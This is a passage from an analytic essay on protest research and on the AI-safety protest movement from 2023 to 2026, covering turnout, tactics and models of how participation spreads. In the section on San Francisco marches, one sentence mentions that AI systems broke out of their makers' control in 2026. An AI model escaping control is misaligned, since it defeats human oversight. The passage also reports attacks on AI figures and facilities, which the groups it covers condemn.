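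Madestam and colleagues also traced some of the steps between the rallies and the election. By 2010, dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers, and their rallies that April were roughly twice the size they would otherwise have been. In a survey that October, people in dry districts were about 6 points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12%. Their representatives in Congress cast about one extra conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored that year. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also 9 points more likely to retire.

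Newspapers probably played a smaller part. In the week of the rallies, papers in dry areas each ran about one more article on the Tea Party than papers in rainy areas, but the gap then mostly disappeared and returned only around a few later events. Madestam and colleagues put more weight on personal contact. They cite interviews in which Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson found that the founders of local groups had often first met at a rally.

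They also doubt that politicians simply learned from the rallies what voters already thought. Good weather raised turnout regardless of local opinion, so a legislator who mistook the larger crowd for greater public anger should have corrected the error as better information arrived. But the effect on votes in Congress was no smaller in 2010 than in 2009.

The estimate of 12 votes per protester is the least reliable part of this evidence. Rain may have made the rallies gloomier or less newsworthy as well as smaller, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes the effects of a better event to attendance. Madestam and colleagues' national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes works out to only about seven per protester.

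Neighbouring counties also share their weather, so the 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than 2,758 independent observations would. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, none of which could have affected a Tea Party rally. About 9% of those days produced a gap in Republican vote share at least as large as the one found for the day of the rallies, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence was stronger when the researchers averaged all their outcomes, as only 2.9% of the other days then gave an effect as large.

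In *Do Protests Work?*, a review of natural experiments, Michael Dickens (2025) rates this study among the best and puts the chance that protests work in at least some contexts at 90%. He has donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work, but he readily rejects studies that support that conclusion. He reads the unchanged Democratic vote as a sign that the rallies raised turnout without changing minds. The October survey suggests they also changed minds, since people in dry districts were more opposed to higher taxes on the rich.

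Unlike most movements, the Tea Party had a major party ready to adopt its demands and an election 18 months away. Its rallies also drew an average of 0.16% of the population, while the 300 people on the London march of February 2026 were about 0.003% of the city's. These differences make it unsafe to apply an estimate from the Tea Party rallies to the London march.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

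Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared the effects of peaceful and violent protests led by black Americans during the civil rights movement, between 1960 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if at least ten people had protested within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election, and matched exposed counties with unexposed ones that had similar populations. The Democratic share of the vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points near peaceful protests and fell by between 2.2 and 5.4 points near violent ones. Because the Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, violence helped the protesters' opponents.

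Wasow used rainfall to test the effect of violence more strictly. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week, and rain that week kept some places quieter. The rainfall comparison suggests that, in counties that were at least 90% white, nearby violence lowered the Democratic vote share that November by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in April, when there was little violence to prevent, had no detectable relation to the vote. Simpler comparisons that don't use rainfall give a loss of less than 2 points. The smaller figure is probably safer, because a week's rain comes from only a few storms.

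Even a loss of about 2 points in the affected counties might have decided the close 1968 election. Wasow assumed that the April violence had cost the Democrats that much, and simulated the contest 10,000 times without the violence. Their candidate, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs.

The evidence that peaceful protest helped is weaker, since Wasow had no rain test for it and the matched counties may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. Dickens leaves this evidence out of his review for that reason. But the timing is suggestive. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, as protests spread, then fell almost as quickly. Front-page headlines followed the same pattern. Presidential campaigns, which many political scientists would expect to lead opinion, did not produce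 similar rises.

Civil rights organisers often scheduled marches in the South for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because there were television stations nearby in Montgomery. Wasow finds that peaceful protest affected the news most when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The Voting Rights Act became law five months after state troopers beat marchers at Selma. Groups that march past AI companies' offices with a police escort can't expect news coverage that contrasts peaceful protesters with violent police.

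Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, urges caution about applying these findings today. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent ones and happened near the twentieth-century peak of racial tension. His own research with two colleagues, which Wasow cites, found that violent protest in Los Angeles moved voters towards the liberal side on some education measures. So violence doesn't always turn voters against a cause, but a movement that relies mainly on the respectability of its experts would be reckless to count on that.

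### Fourteen recent movements

Researchers tend to study famous movements, which are more likely than others to have succeeded. A critic commenting on *Protest movements*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about research by the non-profit Social Change Lab, points out that about one study in 20 would find a statistically significant effect even if a tactic did nothing. A reviewer who collected those studies would think the tactic worked.

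Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, avoid much of this by studying every large wave of American protest they could identify between 2017 and 2022. They started from a database of 110,000 events and found 14 waves with suitable survey data. The protests' subjects included guns, immigration, climate change and the treatment of women. The first Women's March, in January 2017, drew more than 4 million people, while the smallest waves drew fewer than 30,000.

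The researchers looked for a sudden change in national opinion when each wave of protests began. They repeated this for six waves that no particular event had set off, to avoid mistaking the effect of a shooting or a court ruling for the effect of a march. They also compared counties that had many protests with counties that had few. One of their surveys questioned about 1,000 adults every day for 18 months, so even a small shift should have been visible.

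Protests produced a burst of tweets and Google searches, which faded within two weeks. In most cases the protests had no detectable effect on people's views of the issue, their intention to vote or their choice of candidate, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out large effects. After a wave of protests began, more people named the protesters' issue as one of the country's most important problems. But that increase was close to zero for the six waves that had no triggering event, so the triggering events, rather than the protests, probably caused it.

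The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Views on racial discrimination became more liberal and stayed that way for some time, and support for Donald Trump fell. According to The Conversation's *Black Lives Matter protests are shaping how people understand racial inequality*, searches for terms such as "systemic racism" were still considerably higher six months later. A revised version of Gethin and Pons's paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds that the protests increased legislative activity on racial issues, while the other waves had minimal effects on legislation.

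Gethin and Pons suggest that unusually heavy press coverage may explain the exception and, in the revised version, add the protesters' more confrontational tactics. With only one success to examine, they can't tell which mattered. Size does not explain the exception, because the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives against gun violence were all larger. The main cause may instead have been the video of a policeman kneeling on Floyd's neck, which millions of people had watched. One study that Gethin and Pons cite found that racial attitudes changed no more in places with many protests than in places with few.

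Another study used rainfall data to conclude that the protests moved votes to the Democrats in 2020. Dickens rejects this finding because the study fails its own check. Rain in six of nine fortnights when the protests were not happening also appeared to predict the election result, and one of those fortnights began about a month before the main protests.

These findings give little reason to expect a big march to change public opinion by itself. They are less discouraging for superintelligence, because most Americans already had a view on guns or Trump, usually their party's. Opinion may be easier to change on a subject that few people have thought about, although nobody has tested this with protests. Comparing counties also misses any effect that a march has on the whole country at once through television.

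The study could also miss slow effects. The Tea Party's gains came through local groups that took a year and a half to grow, whereas Gethin and Pons rely heavily on surveys taken within weeks or months of a protest. The clearest example of a slow effect is Earth Day, a set of environmental demonstrations across the United States on 22 April 1970. Dickens describes a study by Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy, who found that people in places where it rained that day supported environmental spending less in surveys between 1977 and 1993. Rain on other days had no such effect. Gethin and Pons note that the change was limited to people who were of school age in 1970.

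Vote Earth Now repeats a stronger claim, that places with less protest on Earth Day had dirtier air 20 years later. Dickens is less impressed by this part of the study, because only one of the five pollutants examined showed a clear difference. Even if all the study's findings are right, a protest that works by shaping schoolchildren's opinions would probably take too long to help campaigners against superintelligence.

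### Blocking roads and the radical flank

A movement that wants more attention than an orderly march can get may turn to disruption, such as sitting down in a road. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how the public reacts. Participants learned about protests by movements that included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion activists. In some versions the protesters took extreme action, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, and in others they behaved more moderately.

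In all six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, participants supported a movement less when its protesters took more extreme action. In five of them, participants also became less favourable to the cause itself. These results varied little with participants' politics. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and no longer saw the activists as people like themselves. Feinberg and his colleagues call this a dilemma because the same actions can bring publicity and put pressure on institutions.

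Two of the three later found that one group's unpopular tactics can increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants learned about a more radical group, the movement's radical flank. Support for the moderate group rose when the flank used tactics such as destroying property, but not when it merely made more radical demands.

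The two sets of results are consistent because people judge by comparison. A group that marches with placards may seem extreme to someone who has never met an activist, but it looks reasonable once that person hears about others in the same cause who smash windows. The marchers gain support, while the window-smashers lose it. Whether the cause gains overall depends on which effect is larger. Neither set of experiments measured what legislators did.

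In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, an established and law-abiding environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

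That is a small change, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the blockade. Some people might have begun following climate news that week, and so both noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth. The critic of Social Change Lab also objects that respondents to before-and-after surveys like this one tend to give answers they think the researchers would like. James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, was one of Ostarek's co-authors. But the result agrees with the two online experiments, and it shows little sign of the damage to moderates that critics of disruption predict.

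These findings may not fully apply to AI. Participants in the online experiments knew they were reading about two separate groups, and the British public had known Friends of the Earth for about 50 years, but hardly anyone could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. Leicht's fear of guilt by association is more plausible when groups are new and have similar names. A moderate group can reduce this risk by stating publicly and often what it will not do, as PauseAI has done about violence.

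People who take part in disruptive protests also risk jail. Dozens of Just Stop Oil's protesters have faced jail time, according to Vote Earth Now, which quotes a researcher named Fisher as saying that activists meet repression "when their activism is starting to resonate and work". But they might equally have faced jail for blocking a motorway, whether or not their activism was working.

Hostile press coverage can hurt a protest movement. In *Testing the Attenuation of Protest Paradigm News Coverage Effects*, Gil-López, Ahmed and Taylor (2025) ran two experiments with different versions of a news report, one of which presented protesters as violent, unlawful and disruptive. They tested whether readers who already favoured the cause would resist the hostile version. In the first experiment its effects remained negative, so a group can't assume that its sympathisers will disregard bad publicity.

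### What impresses politicians

The public's reaction matters to a campaign mainly because politicians care about it, but politicians also watch protests themselves. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested what politicians look for in a protest. They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited so that the protesters varied in Tilly's four qualities of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They then asked the politicians how important the issue was, what position they took on it and what they intended to do about it.

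The size and unity of a protest had the most influence on politicians. They moved towards the protesters' position when the crowd was large and when its members agreed about what they wanted. This happened whatever the politicians had thought beforehand, though their existing opinions still mattered a great deal. The experiment is unusual in using real legislators, but it recorded only what they said just after watching a news item.

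Nobody has yet run a comparable test with laws as the outcome. The Human Rights Research Center's *Protests and Legislative Reform* (2025) describes a pilot study that scored the seven largest protests and movements on Tilly's four qualities and looked at the American legislation that followed. Seven cases are far too few to separate the effects of the qualities from one another, let alone from the effect of which party held Congress.

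Commitment may matter more than the Belgian results suggest. The political scientist LaGina Gause, whose work Inkstick's *Legislating Peace and Security* discusses, has a formal model of why legislators respond to some protests more than others. She argues that legislators learn more from a protest when taking part required sacrifice, so people with little money or free time send a stronger signal than comfortable people do. If she is right, a hundred people who each lost a day's wages to march might impress a legislator more than several hundred who marched on a free Saturday.

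Unity is harder to achieve in a coalition, but Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* argues that officials can more easily dismiss a crowd as partisan or marginal when its members all resemble one another. This is compatible with Wouters and Walgrave's result, since a diverse crowd can make a single demand. But their result suggests that a march is less persuasive when half the placards are about water or copyright. Organisers who want a broad crowd would do well to agree on one request and have every speaker repeat it.

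A narrow demand also gives protesters something they can win. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a study of several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world. Of the projects that protesters opposed, 39% of pipelines were stopped, suspended or abandoned by key investors, and 28% of coal projects were cancelled or delayed. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has a reason to choose studies that show they work, and some of these projects would have failed anyway. Still, the figures are far better than the record of the 14 American waves. A ban on superintelligence is a broader demand than stopping a pipeline, which has a set route, a budget and investors who may pull out, because a ban needs national governments to act.

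Peacefulness has the best evidence behind it of the protest features that researchers have studied. Wasow found that violence lost the protesters votes, and Gethin and Pons found backlash only when protests turned violent. But nearly all recent protests were peaceful and most still changed little, so peacefulness only protects a movement from harm. Size and unity help persuade politicians, but some of the largest marches in American history had no measurable effect on public opinion.

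Timing probably matters more than either. The Tea Party rallied when a party out of power was looking for a cause, and Black Lives Matter rallied when much of the country had just seen the same video. The press covered the Black Lives Matter protests heavily partly because of the event in that video, so a small group can't easily get such coverage by marching on an ordinary weekend. It can still recruit, though. The Tea Party's rallies had their most lasting effects through the organisers who met there, so a march of 300 people loses most of its value if nobody takes their names.

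## The protests against AI companies from 2023 to 2026

Protests against AI companies drew a handful of people each when they began in 2023, and by 2026 the larger ones drew a few hundred. Crowd figures from organisers, reporters and sign-up pages are based on different counting methods, so the growth is hard to measure precisely.

### The first protests

PauseAI's own list of protests starts with one outside Google DeepMind's London office from 19 to 22 May 2023. It includes 15 events up to February 2024, six of them in London, though two of the 15 were not officially PauseAI's. The list gives no attendance figures, but the website Future Humanism gives some idea of the scale, describing two or three protesters who heckled the audience at a talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in London in May 2023.

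PauseAI began timing its protests to international summits. It demonstrated at Bletchley Park in November 2023, during the first AI safety summit, and organised protests in May 2024 before the next one, in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Australia. The protesters wanted a global pause and, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models*, wanted the summit to set up an international AI safety agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. PauseAI added protests in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the Paris summit in February 2025. The number of countries is a poor measure of turnout, since thirteen protests of ten people each would total only 130 protesters.

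In June 2025 PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, again outside Google DeepMind. It accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised safety report, a complaint that British politicians repeated in their open letter two months later. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* put the crowd at about 60, and Transformer at a few dozen. The event's sign-up page lists 129 attendees, but such pages usually count everyone who registered, so the real turnout was probably about half that.

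### The hunger strikes and Demis Hassabis

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He had once fasted for 14 days in Miami over climate change. He wanted the company to stop developing AI and use its resources to end the global AI race, and he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter with a security guard asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later Anthropic had not responded publicly, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

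Michaël Trazzi, who later founded Stop the AI Race, began a second hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind, on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet soon joined him. Trazzi's demand was much smaller than that of the first strike. He asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt development of its most advanced models if every other major AI company in the West and China did the same. In *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025), Trazzi said he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, but Sheremet continued.

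About four months later, Hassabis said something close to what Trazzi had asked for. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. This is the clearest success anyone can claim for a protest against an AI company, and the best evidence for it is that the wording of Chang's question closely matches Trazzi's condition.

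However, Hassabis had expressed much the same view three and a half years before the hunger strike. In a March 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, excerpted in the collection *DeepMind*, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether the company had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he said. As AI approached human level, "the best thing to do might be to pause the pushing of the performance" of the systems while the world's best mathematicians studied their limits. In another episode he said he still thought an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, was the best path for the final years of the work, an idea he also raised at Davos.

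His position had arguably hardened by 2026. In 2022 he did not make a pause conditional on competitors' actions, but at Davos he said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. He was also giving a personal opinion in an interview, whereas Trazzi had asked for a commitment from the company. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* called his statement "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected every rival to agree soon. Amodei similarly said at Davos that slowing down would be better for the world but was unrealistic given the state of international relations.

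The hunger strike probably did not change Hassabis's mind, but it may have prompted a journalist to ask him the question, which Chang could confirm or deny. Trazzi chose a demand that Hassabis already half agreed with, which made success more likely but also made it harder to show that the protest caused it.

Hassabis went further in July 2026. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he wanted a new American standards body to receive each new model 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. This is more useful to campaigners than the Davos remark because he specified who would examine the models and what might trigger a slowdown. But by then nearly a year had passed since the hunger strike, and he had many other reasons to propose this.

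### The marches of 2026

The London march of 28 February 2026 was the largest protest about AI that Britain had seen. About 300 people attended at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. Future Humanism compares the 500 with the few dozen who protested the previous June, which exaggerates the growth because it compares a day's total with the size of a single crowd. Peak attendance grew about fivefold in those eight months.

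Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told MIT Technology Review that the movement seemed to be on "a somewhat exponential path", and he told Transformer that the February march would be tiny compared with what came next. On 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, and A News reported "hundreds" of people. If London crowds had kept growing at their earlier rate, a march in late November would have drawn about 1,700.

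Miller's forecast therefore looks too optimistic, though the comparison is slightly unfair to him. PauseAI UK organised the November march without Pull the Plug, its partner in February, so even a crowd of the same size would suggest that PauseAI's own following had grown. Pull the Plug called a separate march for 5 December, starting from the same part of London, with a meeting afterwards to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI.

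Some supporters may prefer separate marches. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a first-hand account of the February march, describes it as mostly about disliking billionaire technology executives, despite its stated purpose. The writer still felt broadly positive about PauseAI and might attend another of its protests, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked.

In the United States, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco four times between March and November. About 200 people joined the first march, on 21 March. A participant recounts in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that passers-by honked and cheered, but that far more people were relaxing in Dolores Park than had joined the march. In July the group drew slightly more than 200 people, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to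 OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The group wanted an international agreement that would stop companies, including Chinese ones, from training larger models but leave existing systems in use.

The group marched on September 17, at the height of a run of alarming news about AI. It walked from OpenAI's headquarters past Anthropic's offices to City Hall and asked employees of both companies to quit. Altman and Amodei were among the speakers at Dreamforce, a conference next door to Anthropic that drew about 43,000 people to the city. Only dozens marched, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

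On 14 November the group gathered outside OpenAI again, five days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. About 150 people attended, according to an AFP report carried by the Greek site Enikos. They wanted the two leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin.

PauseAI had held its own protests in Paris, London and Berlin in September, the week a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A press feature from early October, republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, mentions the protests.

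| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | A pause | No figure in PauseAI's list | – |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | A global pause and an international safety agency | No total | – |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | That Google keep its promises on safety testing | About 60 | *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* |
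| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, London | Individual hunger strikers | An end to development (Anthropic); a conditional pledge to pause (DeepMind) | 3 | The San Francisco Standard |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | That company heads publicly support a pause | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug for the day's total |
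| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About 200 | Unattributed estimate |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An international halt to training larger models | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, via Hindustan Times |
| September 2026 | Paris, London and Berlin | PauseAI | A pause | No figure reported | – |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A local AI emergency and a pause | Dozens | Africanews |
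| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, with rallies announced in about 20 cities | Stop the AI Race | A treaty between the United States and China | About 150 in San Francisco | AFP, via Enikos |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | A halt to the most advanced models | Hundreds | A News |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | Regulation and democratic oversight of AI | Planned | – |

### Why San Francisco's crowds did not grow

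Attendance at San Francisco's marches stayed at about 200 or fell between March and November, even though in those months AI systems broke out of their makers' control, a company researcher publicly predicted disaster, and applications to volunteer for PauseAI multiplied. Many of the people who follow AI most closely live in or near the city, which suggests that worry alone does not bring people to marches.

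Timing explains part of the drop in September. The 17th was a Thursday, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that people were gathering in the morning, when most sympathisers would have been at work. The marches in March and November were both on Saturdays. The difference between 200 and 150 may also mean little, because different people counted the crowds and a reporter's estimate can easily be out by a quarter. Neither the timing nor the counting explains why turnout did not rise.

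One likely reason is that the group spread its effort across more cities. Miller has said that attendance depends on how much work goes into organising a protest, and in November Stop the AI Race was promoting rallies in about 20 cities. People who might have travelled to San Francisco in March could march nearer home in November. If so, the total across all the cities should be well above 200. The organisers could show whether this is right by publishing a head count for each city.

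Some of the July marchers may also have been in the area only for the summer. Aleesa Carbo, who spoke to the Chronicle, studies at Johns Hopkins University, on the other side of the country, and was taking part in an AI safety research fellowship. She doubted that demonstrations alone would be enough but thought they could encourage people to contact their representatives. Other worried people may share her doubts and skip the march.

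The group's changing demands can't have helped. In July it called for an international halt, and in September it asked supporters to lobby the mayor. In November it addressed its demand to two presidents who were about to meet in China, though a crowd in San Francisco has little obvious influence over either. Each request made sense at the time, but a new one every two months gives supporters little sense of progress.

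The results also count against the simplest version of the snowball theory, in which each march makes the next one larger. San Francisco's four marches in eight months showed no sign of such growth. A weaker version could still hold if growth depends on local groups that keep in touch with people between marches, or if the crowds have been too small for most residents to notice. Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley who came in November, was not discouraged. She told AFP that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

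### Disruption and violence

Pull the Plug also uses direct action, which other AI campaigns have rejected. It has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, and its organisers say that an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry funds it. In the autumn of 2026 a few members walked into a dinner at a London hotel where a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out, then posted a video of the protest on Instagram. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed it, had never done anything like it before. She had joined after a summer of alarming news and wanted to show other people that they weren't powerless.

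A few weeks earlier, another member had climbed onto a chair at a packed AI conference in London and made a speech. A clip of it got 153,000 likes on Instagram and the Washington Post covered it, so the speech may have reached more people than any of the marches. But liking a clip takes even less effort than sending a form letter, and most viewers probably live outside Britain, the country whose law Pull the Plug wants to change.

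Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, thinks such tactics could ruin the movement. He called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted an "immune response" from the rest of society that would let AI companies dismiss all their opponents as criminals. Research on radical flanks suggests that PauseAI might look more reasonable by comparison, but its joint march with Pull the Plug in February made the two groups harder to tell apart.

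In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The feature republished by Formosa Deportiva says she is believed to be the first protester against AI jailed for direct action. It also describes several violent attacks that year. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and an attacker fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres. Far-left and anarchist groups have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany.

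These attackers had different targets and probably different motives. Someone who shoots at a politician's house over a local data centre may have no view on superintelligence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Leiden, expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent and thinks more people could turn to it if governments ignore demands for accountability.

PauseAI has condemned violence, and Pull the Plug's website, *Let People Control AI*, describes the group as non-violent. These positions commit the groups' members, but neither group can control a stranger who has read the same warnings. A campaign that tells the public everyone may soon die has to expect a few listeners to take this as a reason to attack someone. It can lower the risk by giving frightened people lawful ways to act.

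## How small gains in participation could multiply

San Francisco's marches did not grow between March and November 2026, but a movement can stay small for years and then grow suddenly. Social scientists have several models of how that happens, and whether one newcomer matters depends on which model best describes the people a campaign is trying to reach.

### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others they need to see rioting before they join in. Thresholds differ because some people want to riot more than others and some have more to lose from an arrest. The risk of arrest falls as more people riot.

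Suppose that in a crowd of 100 people, one has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join a single rioter, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and those two are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still break the window, but nobody would join a lone rioter and the riot would end there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

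Campaigners can take encouragement from this, because one person made the difference between one rioter and 100. But that person had to be willing to join a lone rioter. Adding a bystander who waits for 50 others to join would not restart the stalled riot. An organiser who persuades a stranger to come on a march usually can't tell which kind of person the stranger is.

Crowds are also very hard to predict in this model. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of those crowds would contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% would contain one person who starts and nobody ready to follow. More than half of the crowds would produce at most one rioter, and the rest could produce anything from two rioters to a full riot, even though the mix of thresholds in the city stays the same.

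A bell curve of thresholds, which is more realistic, can produce the same kind of jump. If the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread includes enough people who will join early. In the bell curve that PauseAI's British branch uses, people wait for evidence about AI rather than for one another, so a jump would require the evidence to arrive suddenly.

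A small march is therefore poor evidence of how many people would join a large one. The 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 might have been the start of a crowd of 100,000 that stalled, or they might have been most of the Londoners who would ever march about AI. The conditional pledge to march in Washington is a sensible response to this uncertainty, because people who would march only in a large crowd can sign up before one has formed.

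Real people don't follow their thresholds as strictly as Granovetter's rioters. Some join on a whim, and others stay home even when plenty of people have gone. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members made such mistakes about 3% of the time on average. When thresholds followed the bell curve at its tipping point and nobody made mistakes, a quarter of the crowds reached almost everyone and the others stalled. With mistakes, crowds of 100 reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because somebody eventually joined before their threshold was met and got others to follow.

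This result may not help a stalled campaign, because the simulated crowds were unusually willing. Their average member would join once a quarter of the group had, and there is no evidence that the average voter is so ready to march. Groups of ten also remained unpredictable, since they had few members who might join by mistake and prompt others to follow. Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of small groups to make sure the instigators turn up, and leaders of large ones to focus on raising general enthusiasm. Most local groups campaigning on AI are probably small enough for the first advice to apply.

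### Recruits and dropouts

A simpler model ignores thresholds and counts recruits. Suppose each participant brings in r others on average. A hundred starters bring in 100r people, who bring in another 100r², and so on. If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total number of people who ever take part is

100 / (1 − r)

| Recruits per participant (r) | Total from 100 starters | People added by one more starter, including the starter |
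|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 |

Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the size of the movement, though it means only that 20 participants bring in 19 people instead of 18. The same increase has much less effect at lower values of r. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the total only from 200 to 222. If r is above 1, each round of recruits is larger than the last, and growth continues until willing people run out. Recruiters will notice the shortage well before the whole country has joined, because more and more of their friends will have already joined or refused.

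The recruits that newcomers bring in are the best argument for the claim that each newcomer counts, but the argument depends on r, the average number of people each newcomer recruits. If r is 0.9, a newcomer eventually adds ten people, including themselves, while at 0.1 they add hardly anyone else. PauseAI could estimate its own r by asking new members, in the introductory call it already holds with them, whether an existing member brought them in. If most of them came because of something in the news, r is low even if membership is growing fast, and that growth would stop when the news coverage did.

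Recruitment also takes time. If each round takes three months and r is 0.95, the movement needs more than three years to reach half its eventual total.

A more serious weakness is that the formula counts everyone who ever takes part, including those who came once and never returned, but a march needs people who are still active. Each year's crowd consists of marchers returning from last year and the new people they bring, so it grows only if together they outnumber last year's crowd.

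A movement that keeps more of its protesters can grow without recruiting any faster. The marches that Hong Kong's democrats used to hold every 1 July give some idea of how many return. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) found that between 24% and 43% of university students who marched one year did so again the next. Suppose every ten marchers bring six new people a year. The crowd would then shrink by 16% a year if 24% of marchers returned, but grow by 3% a year if 43% did.

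### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran explained why a population might be much closer to joining a protest than it looks. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the revolutions in eastern Europe two years earlier, he argued that people conceal opinions that could get them into trouble. A citizen who hates the government sees only neighbours who seem content with it. When a few people speak out, those who were almost ready to do so join them, and the rest discover that others share their views. Hardly anyone predicts such a revolution, because people hide the discontent that drives it.

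Da Rui and Fournes expect a similar preference cascade on AI. But a British voter who worries about superintelligence can tell a pollster or a friend without fear of the police, so less opinion is hidden. If most people keep quiet because they are busy or don't care much, hearing others speak up won't make them do the same. The idea fits politicians and AI researchers better, since they have reputations and jobs to lose. It could help explain why so many British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement after staff had predicted that none would.

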